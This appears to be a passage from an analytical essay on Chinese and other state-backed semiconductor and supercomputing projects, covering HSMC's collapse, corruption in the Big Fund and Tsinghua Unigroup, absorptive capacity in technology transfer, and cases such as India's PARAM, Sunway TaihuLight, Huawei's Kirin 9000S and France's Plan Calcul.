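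The factory was much worse than the team. Cao had obtained the plans for an old TSMC plant and hired a contractor with no experience with chip factories. The floor wasn't level, and the ceiling was too low for the lithography machine until builders raised it.

In November 2019 a court in Wuhan suspended HSMC's right to use 220,000 square metres of land after a construction firm complained of unpaid bills. Peng's *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* puts the claim at 41 million yuan, a tiny sum next to HSMC's planned budget of 128 billion. The land was for the second phase, but the dispute halted construction. HSMC still held a ceremony in December to welcome the ASML machine. A month later it mortgaged the machine, still unused, to a local bank for 580 million yuan.

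Chiang resigned in June 2020 and later called the experience a "nightmare". At the end of July the district admitted that HSMC had a huge funding gap and could stall at any time. TechNode's *HSMC promised China's first 7-nm chips. It didn't go well* (2020) reports that officials blamed Covid-19's effect on capital markets in a document they then deleted. Covid can't have been the main cause, because the unpaid bills and the court order came before the first lockdown.

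The district took full ownership in November 2020. On 26 February 2021, HSMC told its remaining staff, more than 240 people, that work would not resume and asked them to resign. By then Cao and other senior executives had disappeared, and the company had not made any chips.

The false credentials and the payments to a relative's firm support 36Kr's view that HSMC was a fraud from the start. A former engineer told the South China Morning Post that the team lacked only money, and that may also be true of the engineering side. Restrictions on foreign technology had little to do with the collapse. HSMC received its ASML machine, and an executive told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that suppliers held back most of the other equipment because of payment problems (*Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ*, 2021).

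### What the failures cost

*$18.5 Billion Wuhan Chip Plant in Danger of Stalling* (Yang, 2020) reports district figures showing that 112.3 billion yuan of HSMC's planned 128 billion never arrived, which leaves 15.7 billion, or about $2 billion. Press accounts often treat the whole planned budget as money lost. Peng writes that 128 billion yuan "vanished", then says it is unclear how much of it HSMC ever received. The China Project's *Mayhem in China's semiconductor industry as 'chips madmen' are arrested* describes the site as derelict after an investment of 128 billion.

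| HSMC's money | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Planned budget, both phases | 128 |
| Planned budget, first phase | 52 |
| Received by mid-2020 | about 15.7 |
| Promised by the private owner, commitment not met | 1.8 |
| First investment by the district | 0.2 |

HSMC therefore received about 12% of its planned budget and less than a third of what the first phase alone required. This total is consistent with 36Kr's account. At 1.5 billion yuan a month, it would have risen from 6.5 billion to 15.7 billion in about six months, and construction largely stopped in the second half of 2019. The final loss could be somewhat smaller because other firms can use the land and the lithography machine, but unpaid suppliers and workers also lost money.

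Planned budgets also inflate the estimated total loss from failed factories. Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* says that around a dozen projects cost investors $50 billion to $100 billion. The amounts it lists add up to about $67 billion to $76 billion. More than half of that is HSMC's $19 billion and a $24 billion memory factory that its sponsor cancelled. The list also seems to include one company twice, as Dehuai and HiDM. The true loss was probably much lower.

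### Fraud, hopeless projects and duplication

Before HSMC closed, Cao became chief executive of a second scheme, Quanxin, which launched in Jinan in 2019 with local government backing and the same goal of making 14 nm chips. Quanxin ordered no equipment, built no factory and suspended operations in 2021. In Huaian, a city in Jiangsu province, Dehuai planned to make image sensors but never completed its plant. Tom's Hardware reports that Dehuai made false claims about its progress and that anti-corruption officials had arrested key executives by mid-2021. The organisers of such a fraud can profit whether or not the factory ever works, so more money doesn't help.

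Other projects seem to have been honest but had little chance. Jiangsu Advanced Memory Semiconductor, also in Huaian, attracted about $1.8 billion to make phase-change memory, which stores data by altering the structure of a material. It had working chips by 2019, but a year later it couldn't pay for equipment or salaries. It entered bankruptcy in 2023, and a rescue collapsed in 2025 when the buyer failed to provide the money it had promised. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries abandoned its planned $10 billion factory in Chengdu in 2018 because of its own financial trouble. Huali, a Chinese foundry, took over the empty site in 2023.

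Duplication can be wasteful even when every firm is competent. Two similar factories compete for the same engineers and customers, and both may end up too small to raise their yields and lower their costs. The conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup helped create Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of flash storage in Wuhan. While YMTC was still far behind its foreign rivals, Unigroup planned another flash factory in Chengdu and a DRAM business. It dropped both plans in 2022.

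These problems need different remedies. Auditors can catch a company that pays its director's brother for slides, but engineers are needed to recognise that an honest plan is hopeless. Only a body that sees all the projects can stop two competent firms from building the same thing. Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM maker on the same list, doesn't fit this pattern, since it stalled after the United States cut off its access to American technology.

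### Tsinghua Unigroup

Unigroup was once China's most ambitious chip investor. *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025) reports that its assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019 under its chairman, Zhao Weiguo. Unigroup bought the phone-chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA, a majority of the networking firm H3C, and the French component maker Linxens.

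Unigroup paid for much of this with short-term debt, although chip factories take years to earn anything. Lenders had tolerated the risk partly because Tsinghua University backed the company. The university began to withdraw in 2018, and from March 2019 Unigroup could not sell new bonds. It defaulted in November 2020, entered bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021, and passed to new owners in 2022.

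In May 2025 a court in Jilin gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which Chinese courts normally commute to a prison term. It found that he had let an associate's companies buy, at a low price, property that Unigroup should have bought, which gained them more than 470 million yuan. He had also handed profitable business to associates and overpaid them for services, which cost the state more than 890 million yuan and a listed company a further 46 million. These sums total about 1.4 billion yuan, or 0.5% of Unigroup's assets in 2019, which is too little to explain the default. Corruption could have influenced which projects Zhao chose, but funding long-term investments with short-term debt would have been dangerous even if he had been honest.

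Caixin found that the case partly concerned the construction of YMTC's own campus. So the graft reached a project that went on to succeed.

### The national chip fund

The central government created the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, in 2014. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204.2 billion in its second and 344 billion in its third, which began in 2024. In July 2022 investigators began investigating the people who ran it. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022) reports that at least six current and former executives of the fund and its management company came under investigation within a month. They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had headed the management company until 2020.

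The Communist Party expelled Lu in January 2023 on suspicion of bribery, embezzlement and abuse of office, and passed his case to prosecutors. Three years later the courts had still not tried Lu or Ding, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. In a smaller case, a Ningbo court sentenced two former executives of a SMIC subsidiary to four years each for embezzlement in November 2023, according to TechNode's *Chinese chip company NSI's former executives sentenced to four years for embezzlement* (2024).

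Without trials, it is hard to tell how much the fund lost to corruption. An insider told The China Project that the cost of building a chip factory rose from no more than 200 million yuan in the fund's early years to nearly 2 billion, with little sign of where the money went. But this is one anonymous claim, and later factories may have cost more because they were bigger.

The fund did put most of its money into firms that could make chips. More than 67% went to foundries, including SMIC and its domestic rival Hua Hong, according to the South China Morning Post. In *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, Luo, Song and Xie compared companies the fund invested in with others over time and found that the investment raised their value by easing their access to finance. A company's value can also rise because investors expect further state support, so the increase is only indirect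 evidence of better technology.

### Why local governments backed weak projects

The central government sets goals, and local officials compete to meet them because visible results help their careers. The incentive was especially strong in Dongxihu because YMTC was already succeeding in a rival development zone of the same city. In the first half of 2020, at least 29 cities secured semiconductor projects.

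Few of these governments could judge a technical plan. HSMC claimed it would make everything from 90 nm to 7 nm chips, a range specialists found absurd, but the district funded it anyway. Some warnings took little expertise to understand. Asia Financial recounts that a commentator named Wang publicly questioned the 14 nm plan because HSMC had only 203 full-time employees in 2019, while SMIC's research team alone had 2,530. The district itself reported that year that investment was slower than expected. But once the district had paid in several billion yuan, stopping would have meant admitting a loss.

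Subsidies rewarded construction before anyone knew whether a factory would work. A company that started building could claim support from local and central government and collect large security deposits from contractors. But central government support required more than breaking ground, and HSMC never qualified because it hadn't completed the land purchases and environmental reports for its second phase. These requirements probably limited the loss, though they didn't assess the company's engineering.

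The penalty for failure often came late or not at all. Suppose an official gains a benefit R when a project breaks ground and suffers a penalty P if superiors later blame that official for its failure. If the project fails with probability f, and the blame arrives in time with probability q, backing it pays whenever

R > q × f × P

Suppose an official gains R from backing a project and loses 3R if blamed for its failure. If the project is 95% likely to fail but the official has only a 20% chance of being blamed when it does, the expected penalty is 0.57R. That is less than the benefit, so the official backs it. If the chance of blame rises to 80%, the expected penalty is 2.28R and the official refuses. But at 80%, a serious project with an even chance of success carries an expected penalty of 1.2R, so a cautious official rejects that project too.

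In October 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, warned officials that whoever supported a project would answer for major losses. The rule should discourage schemes like HSMC. It could also make officials avoid good projects that take a long time to pay off, unless they get credit for taking reasonable risks.

### Can a few successes pay for the failures?

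Defenders of the Chinese approach argue that the state can't find winners without waste. 36Kr's article cites solar panels and electric cars, where subsidies encouraged fraud and overexpansion before Chinese firms became world leaders. An investor quoted by the South China Morning Post compared HSMC to a dead whale because other firms would absorb its people and equipment. Many of its engineers did find new jobs quickly.

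The argument has a simple mathematical basis. If a state funds n projects and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project independently has a 5% chance of success, ten projects give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%. So a state that funds many projects can lose most of its money and still get the chipmaker it needs.

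An AI chip requires success in several fields at once, such as logic, memory, packaging and equipment. If four fields each have a 92% chance of producing a capable firm, the chance that all four do is a little over 70%. If each field has only ten projects and a 40% chance, it falls to under 3%. The projects also aren't independent when they all need the same machine and can't buy it. If fifty foundries can't get EUV lithography machines, funding another doesn't remove that obstacle. Solar panels are an imperfect precedent because their makers could buy much of their early equipment abroad.

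Three companies financed by this system have survived. One of them, CXMT, makes DRAM in Hefei, a city that had turned Cao away. The local government became its largest shareholder group and stayed invested through years of losses. In July 2026 CXMT listed in Shanghai, and its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026) put the company's value at 3.3 trillion yuan and Hefei's paper profit at about 1.16 trillion. That profit is more than 70 times what HSMC received, and more than all three phases of the Big Fund combined. However, Hefei couldn't sell its whole stake at that price, and CXMT was worth about 580 billion yuan at the offer price.

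YMTC is from the same city as HSMC and had Unigroup as a sponsor. The Big Fund's first phase owns about 12% of YMTC's parent company, and Caixin's *Yangtze Memory Moves Toward Listing With Trillion-Yuan Valuation in Sight* (2026) puts the total stake of state-owned bodies at over 92%. YMTC survived both Unigroup's default and American export restrictions. Baptista reported for Reuters that YMTC made a profit of 14.2 billion yuan in 2025, almost as much as HSMC received in total, and 33.4 billion in the first three months of 2026.

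SMIC fits the portfolio argument less well. It dates from around 2000, so the Big Fund gave more money to an existing chipmaker rather than discovering one among many start-ups. SMIC now mass-produces 7 nm-class chips, which HSMC only promised, but its record supports backing experienced firms more than funding everyone.

We can't tell from three survivors how often such bets work. According to a Caixin calculation carried by Communications Today, some 50 large chipmakers had taken in 1.7 trillion yuan by the end of 2019, which would put HSMC's share below 1%. That total may include planned budgets, since the first two phases of the Big Fund and the main local chip funds came to only about 640 billion yuan. Still, the successes are large enough that money wasted on failed factories clearly didn't stop China from building a memory industry.

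China's economy is so large that the country can afford failures that would have crippled East Germany, even though bank loans and tax breaks would add to the spending counted here. East Germany's chip programme took perhaps 8% of net industrial investment. All three phases of the Big Fund and the local funds add up to about 1 trillion yuan over more than a decade, which is less than 1% of China's output in 2024 alone.

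Waste would be fatal if it used up something money couldn't replace. Engineers might be one example. At its peak, HSMC's staff was about a sixth the size of SMIC's research team, though not all of them were researchers. The failures would do serious damage if strong firms left production lines idle for lack of engineers who had gone to doomed start-ups, or if imported machines sat unused and their suppliers couldn't legally replace them. HSMC mortgaged one DUV machine capable of 7 nm work, while SMIC already had about ten, according to Caixin's *Wuhan's Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project Isn't as Special as Local Officials* (2020). Tying up a dozen such machines would have mattered more than the 15.7 billion yuan.

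Repeated failure in one essential field would be another bad sign, because profits from memory chips can't make up for a missing lithography industry. Cutting funding for capable firms after a scandal would also be a bad sign, but the Big Fund's third phase, which followed the arrests, was its largest.

The survivors also have to last beyond the current boom. AI data centres have caused a worldwide memory shortage, and experts quoted in *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready for* (Ang, 2026) disagree about whether CXMT's rise is temporary. The research firm Counterpoint, cited in *A Chinese chip maker's shares surged 466% in their first day* (Chan, 2026), estimates that CXMT needs at least 15% of the world market to compete in the long run and forecasts that it will have about 11% by 2028. If CXMT and YMTC keep improving their chips through the next fall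 in prices without a rescue, the case that China could afford the waste will be much stronger.

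## Why does bought or stolen technology often fail to work in new hands?

HSMC bought an advanced lithography machine but ran out of money before it could make a chip. Other buyers had money, machines and full instructions but still produced very little. The usual explanation is weak absorptive capacity, meaning that the buyers had trouble recognising, mastering and applying outside knowledge. The concept comes from research on companies, notably Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990).

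### Why learning depends on earlier learning

Cohen and Levinthal argued that what a firm can learn depends largely on what it already knows. They started from research on individual learners. In one study, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood the concepts behind the commands. Chipmakers with experience of one generation of chips have a similar advantage when they start on the next.

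Firms build up this knowledge by doing research, by manufacturing and by sending staff for advanced training. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could quickly buy it by hiring experts or taking over another company. Newcomers don't know the firm's routines and particular problems, and even a brilliant engineer is of limited use if the existing staff know too little to understand the explanation.

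On this view, research produces new knowledge and also helps a firm use other people's. A simplified version of their model is

new knowledge = own research + γ × outside knowledge

where γ is the share of outside knowledge that the firm can use, and rises with the firm's own research. Suppose there are 100 units of knowledge outside. A firm that does 10 units of research and can use 30% of the outside knowledge gains 40 units. If it cuts its research to 2 units because spies are supplying foreign designs, and γ falls to 5%, it gains only 7. So stolen designs are a poor substitute for research, even when there are plenty of them.

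The model also implies that leaving a fast-moving field can be hard to reverse. A firm that stops investing loses the knowledge it needs to judge new developments, so it may not notice when the field becomes worth re-entering, and by then re-entry costs more. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout". A country that imports all its advanced chips for twenty years runs the same risk if the supply stops.

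### What a recipe leaves out

Some of the knowledge firms need is tacit, meaning people gain it through experience and can't fully write it down. In plasma etching, for example, a machine turns gas into plasma, an electrically charged gas that eats away the exposed parts of a wafer. Engineers choose a "recipe" of pressure, electrical power, gas flows and temperature. There may be trillions of possible recipes, but each test costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically try about a hundred.

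Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, turned this work into a game in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). They built a simulator for etching a deep, narrow hole. Each recipe a player tried cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch. Only 0.003% of random recipes met the target, so a blind search would take about 33,000 attempts on average. The best engineer met the target for $105,000, enough for about 84 recipes in batches of four.

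In the game, three senior engineers, each with more than seven years of experience, spent about half as much as three juniors to make the same progress. All six had doctorates, so formal education probably doesn't explain the difference. The groups were tiny, but the result gives a rough estimate of how much money experience saves.

Three computer algorithms did badly alone, beating the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. But when the engineer did the early exploration and the best algorithm took over, the median cost fell to $52,000. A denied actor with a few experts could therefore use software to do part of their work. Unlike current AI models, these algorithms started with no knowledge of plasma, so AI might now be able to replace more of the engineers' experience than the algorithms did in the game.

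A spy who steals a finished manufacturing recipe doesn't have to search for it, but the recipe works only if the new machine behaves like the old one. Intel had trouble with this even when it moved processes between its own factories, where a detail as small as the length of a cooling hose could ruin the result. It responded with a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which engineers tried to match even the colour of workers' gloves and the type of lighting, China Daily (2006) reported. Employees spent more than a year at a development lab in Oregon, each learning a small part of the new process to take home. A thief gets the documents without this training, which Intel thought was worthwhile even though it owned all the documents and could ask the inventors anything.

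Small differences in skill add up because a chip goes through hundreds of steps. If each of 500 steps goes right 99.9% of the time, 61% of chips make it through without a fault. At 99.5% per step, only 8% do. A newcomer can be almost as good as the leader at every step and still lose money on every wafer.

### The Yerevan memory plant

The Japanese built and equipped a memory plant in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, and handed it over ready to run, as a "turnkey" plant, in December 1976. It made plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on thin wires. According to the CIA, the deal included enough documentation for the Soviets to build copies of the plant.

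The contract called for the Yerevan plant to have a capacity of 120 million bits a year, more than the plants in Japan could make. In its first 18 months, the plant made fewer than 8 million bits, or about one megabyte of storage. That was less than 4.5% of the 180 million it could have made in that time.

The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. If that explanation came from the equipment supplier, the supplier had an interest in giving it. But the slow start that new factories often have can hardly account for a shortfall of more than 95% over a year and a half. A month's production with imported metal would have shown whether the diagnosis was right.

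If it was right, the plant's engineers may have understood the process well, and more training wouldn't have helped them because the weakness was in another industry. Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity covers what a firm knows, but for a country it has to include the suppliers too.

The Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, the year of the handover. This type of memory cost about $1 per bit, while most other types cost pennies or less. The purchase may still have made military sense, because plated-wire memory keeps its data without power and withstands radiation. American engineers used it in the guidance computers of several nuclear missiles. The plant could do little for Soviet computing in general, since even at full capacity it would have made only 15 megabytes of memory a year.

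Output quotas also discouraged Soviet managers from using technology that their factories could have mastered. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (1979) adds that even a successful change benefited managers only briefly, because planners raised the quota the following year. Suppose a plant has a quota of 100 units a year, and installing a new machine stops work for three months. The manager delivers 75 units and loses the bonus. If the machine then raises output to 120, the manager earns one bonus before planners raise the quota, so even a competent manager might well prefer to keep the old machine.

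### Has imitation become harder?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) applied absorptive capacity to states that copy weapons, counting laboratories, test facilities, factories, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects as part of that capacity. They disputed the assumption, held by many scholars of international relations, that latecomers have an advantage because they can skip the leader's research and mistakes. They argued that this works only if the latecomer can easily build the capacity to use foreign know-how and the know-how itself spreads easily, and that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

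A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Engineers have to make sure that the parts work together, and 500 parts form about 125,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. In most pairs, the parts never affect each other, but engineers often learn which ones do only by building and testing the aircraft. That knowledge ends up spread across thousands of people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a defector could reveal only a fraction of what the team knew.

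Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

A lack of suitable machines can also be an obstacle. The Soviet Union obtained information about quiet American submarine propellers from the Walker spy ring, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviets machines that were. The stolen information became far more useful once these arrived, which suggests that controls on a few critical machines can matter more than keeping designs secret.

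Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison of two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its battleships were clearly worse than Britain's. It still copied the *Dreadnought* within three to five years, helped by its strong steel and chemical industries. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had far more access to foreign technology than Germany had, and it also spied on a large scale. Twenty years later, Gilli and Gilli judged its J-20 still inferior to the American F-22.

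Two cases are too few to settle the question, and the comparison is flawed because advanced weapons now take everyone longer to develop, including the leader. If the United States needs two decades to develop a new fighter, a copier that also needs two decades isn't obviously bad at copying. A fairer test would compare the copier's time and cost with the leader's.

Determination doesn't remove a state's need for experience. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the past decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. He was answering political scientists' most common objection, that a sufficiently determined state will find a way. His example leaves open whether a state can gain experience over time by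 funding many failed attempts.

Robert Farley, another scholar, pointed out that China was already ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may be worth little, because a tiny flaw can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Their reply is reasonable for fighters but weak for computing, because a chip with half the speed still does half the work. A country can therefore make up for some of the gap with more chips and electricity.

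The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) questions comparisons with the Soviet Union because China's place in global supply chains and research gives it ready access to knowledge that Soviet agents struggled to find. Gilli and Gilli partly anticipated this objection by choosing China as a case where imitation should have been easy. But the benefits of these links may take decades to appear, and Gilli and Gilli's study ended in 2018.

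Later evidence for their thesis is mixed. RUSI, a British defence think tank, judged in *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* (January 2026) that Chinese air power was a greater threat to Western forces than in 2020. According to RUSI estimates reported in Firstpost's *More 5th-generation fighter jets with China, more combat-hardened pilots in Russia*, the J-20 fleet grew from about 50 aircraft in 2020 to at least 320, and annual production rose from about 20 to 120. However, Chinese jet engines may last only a quarter as long as Western ones, according to 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon*. China therefore produces a stealth fighter in volume without having matched Western engines. Gilli and Gilli were right that imitation would be slow, but anyone who concluded from their article that the J-20 would remain a small problem was wrong within about six years.

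Their argument only partly applies to chips. Chipmaking, like fighter production, depends heavily on tacit knowledge and tiny tolerances. But they also argued that civilian industry no longer helps a country much with advanced weapons, and that doesn't apply to AI chips because the same foundries make phone processors. A Chinese foundry can learn from making millions of ordinary chips for sale before it attempts a large AI chip.

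### Russia after 1991

Russia lacked that kind of market. It inherited the Zelenograd factories, but its electronics industry still worked mainly for the military. In Asia Times in 2022, Stephen Bryen called Mikron the last hope of Russian chipmaking and said it was still developing technology more than 20 and perhaps 30 years old. Angstrem, which had followed Intel's 4-kilobit memory chip within a year in the 1970s, was reportedly in bankruptcy.

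Angstrem-T, an offshoot of the Russian chipmaker Angstrem, had bought a used production line from the American chipmaker AMD. Buying old equipment can be a sensible way to learn, since it is cheaper and its faults are better known, but engineers have to run a line to learn from it. Bryen mentions legal claims against former Angstrem-T directors over "missing" equipment, which raise the possibility of fraud but don't prove it.

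Russian engineers could still design processors, such as Baikal and Elbrus, but TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan until it stopped supplying Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. TSMC's process was far better than any Russian factory's. However, Russian factories got no practice from these orders and couldn't take over when TSMC withdrew. This looks like lockout, and it shows that designing chips doesn't maintain the skill needed to manufacture them.

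In Russia, absorptive capacity is hard to separate from other possible causes of failure. Mikron was also short of money for a new foundry and equipment, and Bryen puts much of the blame on Western export controls in the 1980s. He also blames a purge of Jewish engineers after 1964, including Joel Barr, an American defector who had helped to found Zelenograd. Losing them must have hurt, but it probably wasn't decisive if Zelenograd stayed within three years of foreign designs until 1980, as its own historians estimate.

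The lack of civilian customers may have done more lasting damage. Bryen compares Russia with an American programme of the 1980s in which the Pentagon spent more than $2 billion on fast military chips, but commercial processors outperformed them. The United States could recover from that mistake because its commercial firms kept improving, whereas Russia had no comparable industry to rely on.

### How can absorptive capacity be measured in advance?

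"Weak absorptive capacity" can easily become another name for failure. If the only evidence for it is a factory's low output, it can't also explain that low output. A useful measure has to be available before the results and differ between projects that later succeed and projects that later fail.

Cohen and Levinthal used research spending divided by sales. This figure is easy to find for many companies, but it measures effort, and a state can put a lot of effort into a hopeless project. Past cases give a rough idea of how this and other early signs would have performed:

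| Early sign | Case | Reading at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | East German microelectronics | Strong: about a third of the country's research staff | Failure |
| Output of the previous generation | East German megabit chip | Weak: no stable production of the 64-kilobit chip by the end of 1987 | Failure |
| Quality of the previous generation | German battleships before 1906 | Weak: clearly worse than British ships | Success |
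| Staff compared with a working rival | HSMC in 2019 | Weak: 203 employees, against 2,530 researchers at SMIC | Failure |

For East Germany, the state of the previous chip predicted the outcome correctly and research effort did not. The same kind of test would have been too pessimistic about German battleships. A possible reason, from Gilli and Gilli's theory, is that simpler technology is easier to catch up with, so the test may work better for chips than it did for ships. HSMC's small staff was a warning sign, but the project also had fraudulent founders and too little money, so its case can't show that understaffing alone would have made it fail.

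Direct trials would be better where possible. Before signing the Yerevan contract, Soviet officials could have sent local metal to Japan and asked the supplier to run it through an existing plant. A chipmaker could give its engineers a simulated etching problem like Lam Research's and compare their costs with those of experienced teams elsewhere. Both trials would cost very little compared with a factory, and either could reveal a weakness in time to fix it.

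Outside forecasters can rarely test a foreign company's metals or engineers, but they can sometimes find out how long its last production line took to reach rated output after the machines were installed, and how much foreign help it needed. If that took four years with foreign engineers on site, a plan to do it in one year without them needs a specific explanation, such as experienced staff moving over from the old line. Forecasters should also decide in advance how slow a start would count as evidence of weak absorptive capacity, because almost any start looks slow after a project has failed.

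## Which denied projects succeeded, and why?

Many of the failed projects had interfering officials, weak suppliers or dishonest managers. Studying failures alone can't show that these faults caused them, because successful projects may have had the same faults. For example, the construction of YMTC's campus involved corruption, but YMTC still became a profitable chipmaker.

A fault helps to predict failure only if it is more common among failures than among successes. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

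odds of failure given the fault = prior odds of failure × (share of failures with the fault ÷ share of successes with the fault)

Studying only failed projects can't show whether official interference predicts failure, because that also depends on how often officials interfered in successful projects. Suppose they interfered in 80% of failures. If they also interfered in 80% of successes, knowing about the interference doesn't improve the forecast. If they interfered in only 20% of successes, interference is four times as common among failures, and finding it in a project raises an even chance of failure to 80%.

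### India's PARAM

India decided in 1987 to build its own supercomputer. It had tried to buy an American one for weather forecasting but ran into US export restrictions, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer*. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* mentions only "delays" in getting the machine, a Cray X-MP, so the US may never have refused the sale outright.

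In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years and 375 million rupees, or about $12 million. It had to deliver a machine with a peak speed of 1 gigaflop, a billion arithmetic operations per second. India's best computers at the time peaked below a hundredth of that. The other goals, listed in C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, were modest and included a "plausible" speed on real programs and three or four large working applications.

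C-DAC's engineers reached the target by connecting many cheap processors. They chose the Transputer, a chip the British firm Inmos had designed for such networks. They took a 64-processor prototype to a conference in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full 256-processor PARAM 8000 in August 1991.

Patnaik reports that the project finished on time and within budget. Whether it stayed within budget depends on which figure is right, because C-DAC's slides give 300 million rupees and Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the spending at 370 million. The magazine puts the cost of an advanced Cray at up to 300 million. By the magazine's figures, India paid more for its first machine than a Cray would have cost, but it also got an organisation of 200 scientists and more than a million lines of software.

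PARAM's peak speed was a little over 1 gigaflop, but real programs ran at only 10–20% of that. In 1992 C-DAC switched to faster Intel processors, and a machine with 16 of them ran programs about as fast as the old one had with 256. C-DAC had designed everything except the chips, so its machines could improve quickly as long as foreign companies kept selling it better chips. They still trailed American computers. A later 16-processor PARAM had a sixth of the peak speed of a Silicon Graphics machine with the same number of processors.

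### China's Sunway TaihuLight

In February 2015 the United States restricted exports to a Chinese military university and to supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin (Federal Register, 2015). CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reports that officials refused Intel a licence to keep supplying them. The Guangzhou centre operated Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the TOP500 ranking with 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's score. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) described TaihuLight's processors as "exclusively designed and built in China".

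TaihuLight was already under way when the ban came, though it looks like a rapid response. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, writes that it was due to get the new Chinese chips anyway. The same research centre had built a smaller supercomputer with an earlier version of the chip in 2011. The chip's speed rose about 22-fold in the five years between the two machines, or roughly 85% a year.

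The 2015 restrictions didn't name the Wuxi centre either. The United States added it and the chip design centre in Shanghai only in April 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). The ban mainly affected Tianhe-2, which had been widely expected to reach about 100 petaflops with new Intel chips well before TaihuLight was ready.

TaihuLight's weakness was memory bandwidth. Each processor could do about 3 trillion operations per second but could fetch only 136.5 billion bytes per second from memory, so a program had to do about 22 operations on every byte to keep the processor busy. The benchmark behind the ranking reuses its data heavily, which suits such a machine, but many scientific programs don't. Even so, two simulation programs sustained 30 to 40 petaflops, about as fast as Tianhe-2 ran the benchmark. TaihuLight was therefore useful for research, but its builders didn't reveal which manufacturing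 process they had used, and there is no public evidence that they could have made the chip at a competitive price.

### Huawei's 2023 phone chip

Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020 because of US restrictions. Three years later it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, recognised features of SMIC's manufacturing on the chip. Its engineers measured the spacing of the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. The circuits were denser than SMIC's 14 nm process allowed but less dense than a 5 nm chip's, and the engineers concluded that this was a 7 nm chip made without EUV lithography.

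Faking the results of a teardown like this is much harder than fooling the experts who endorsed the Hanxin-1, because printing a new name on the package doesn't change the spacing of the transistors. But a teardown doesn't reveal the yield or the cost. Better evidence of volume came in 2024, when Huawei's next flagship phone used a chip that SMIC mass-produced on the same process, according to Sohail in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*.

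The chip covers only 107 square millimetres, so it is weak evidence that SMIC could also make large AI chips at a reasonable cost. Manners (2024) reports in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process* that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the chip was "years behind" American ones. Her description was fair, although she was defending export controls that her department enforced. Phones with 7 nm chips from TSMC had been on sale since 2018, which puts the lag at about five years. SMIC also relied on imported lithography machines.

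### France's Plan Calcul

In 1964 the American firm Control Data introduced the CDC 6600, then the world's fastest computer, and France's atomic energy commission wanted one. The US government refused the export licence in May 1965. In *Les supercalculateurs*, Mounier-Kuhn (2013) links the refusal to President Kennedy's 1963 policy of making American help depend on France's nuclear policy and its role in NATO. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry.

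The programme never seriously tried to replace the missing machine. It concentrated on mid-range business computers, and its plans for a large one stayed vague. France also got the CDC 6600 fairly quickly. In an October 1966 compromise, the United States lifted the ban for the commission's civilian side but kept it for the weapons division. The civilian side received the machine a year later. France still tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, though by then the civilian side had owned the machine for ten months.

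The embargo on the weapons division didn't leave the rest of France short of computers. In 1969 the country had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. The new national manufacturer, CII, therefore had to compete with American companies in its home market.

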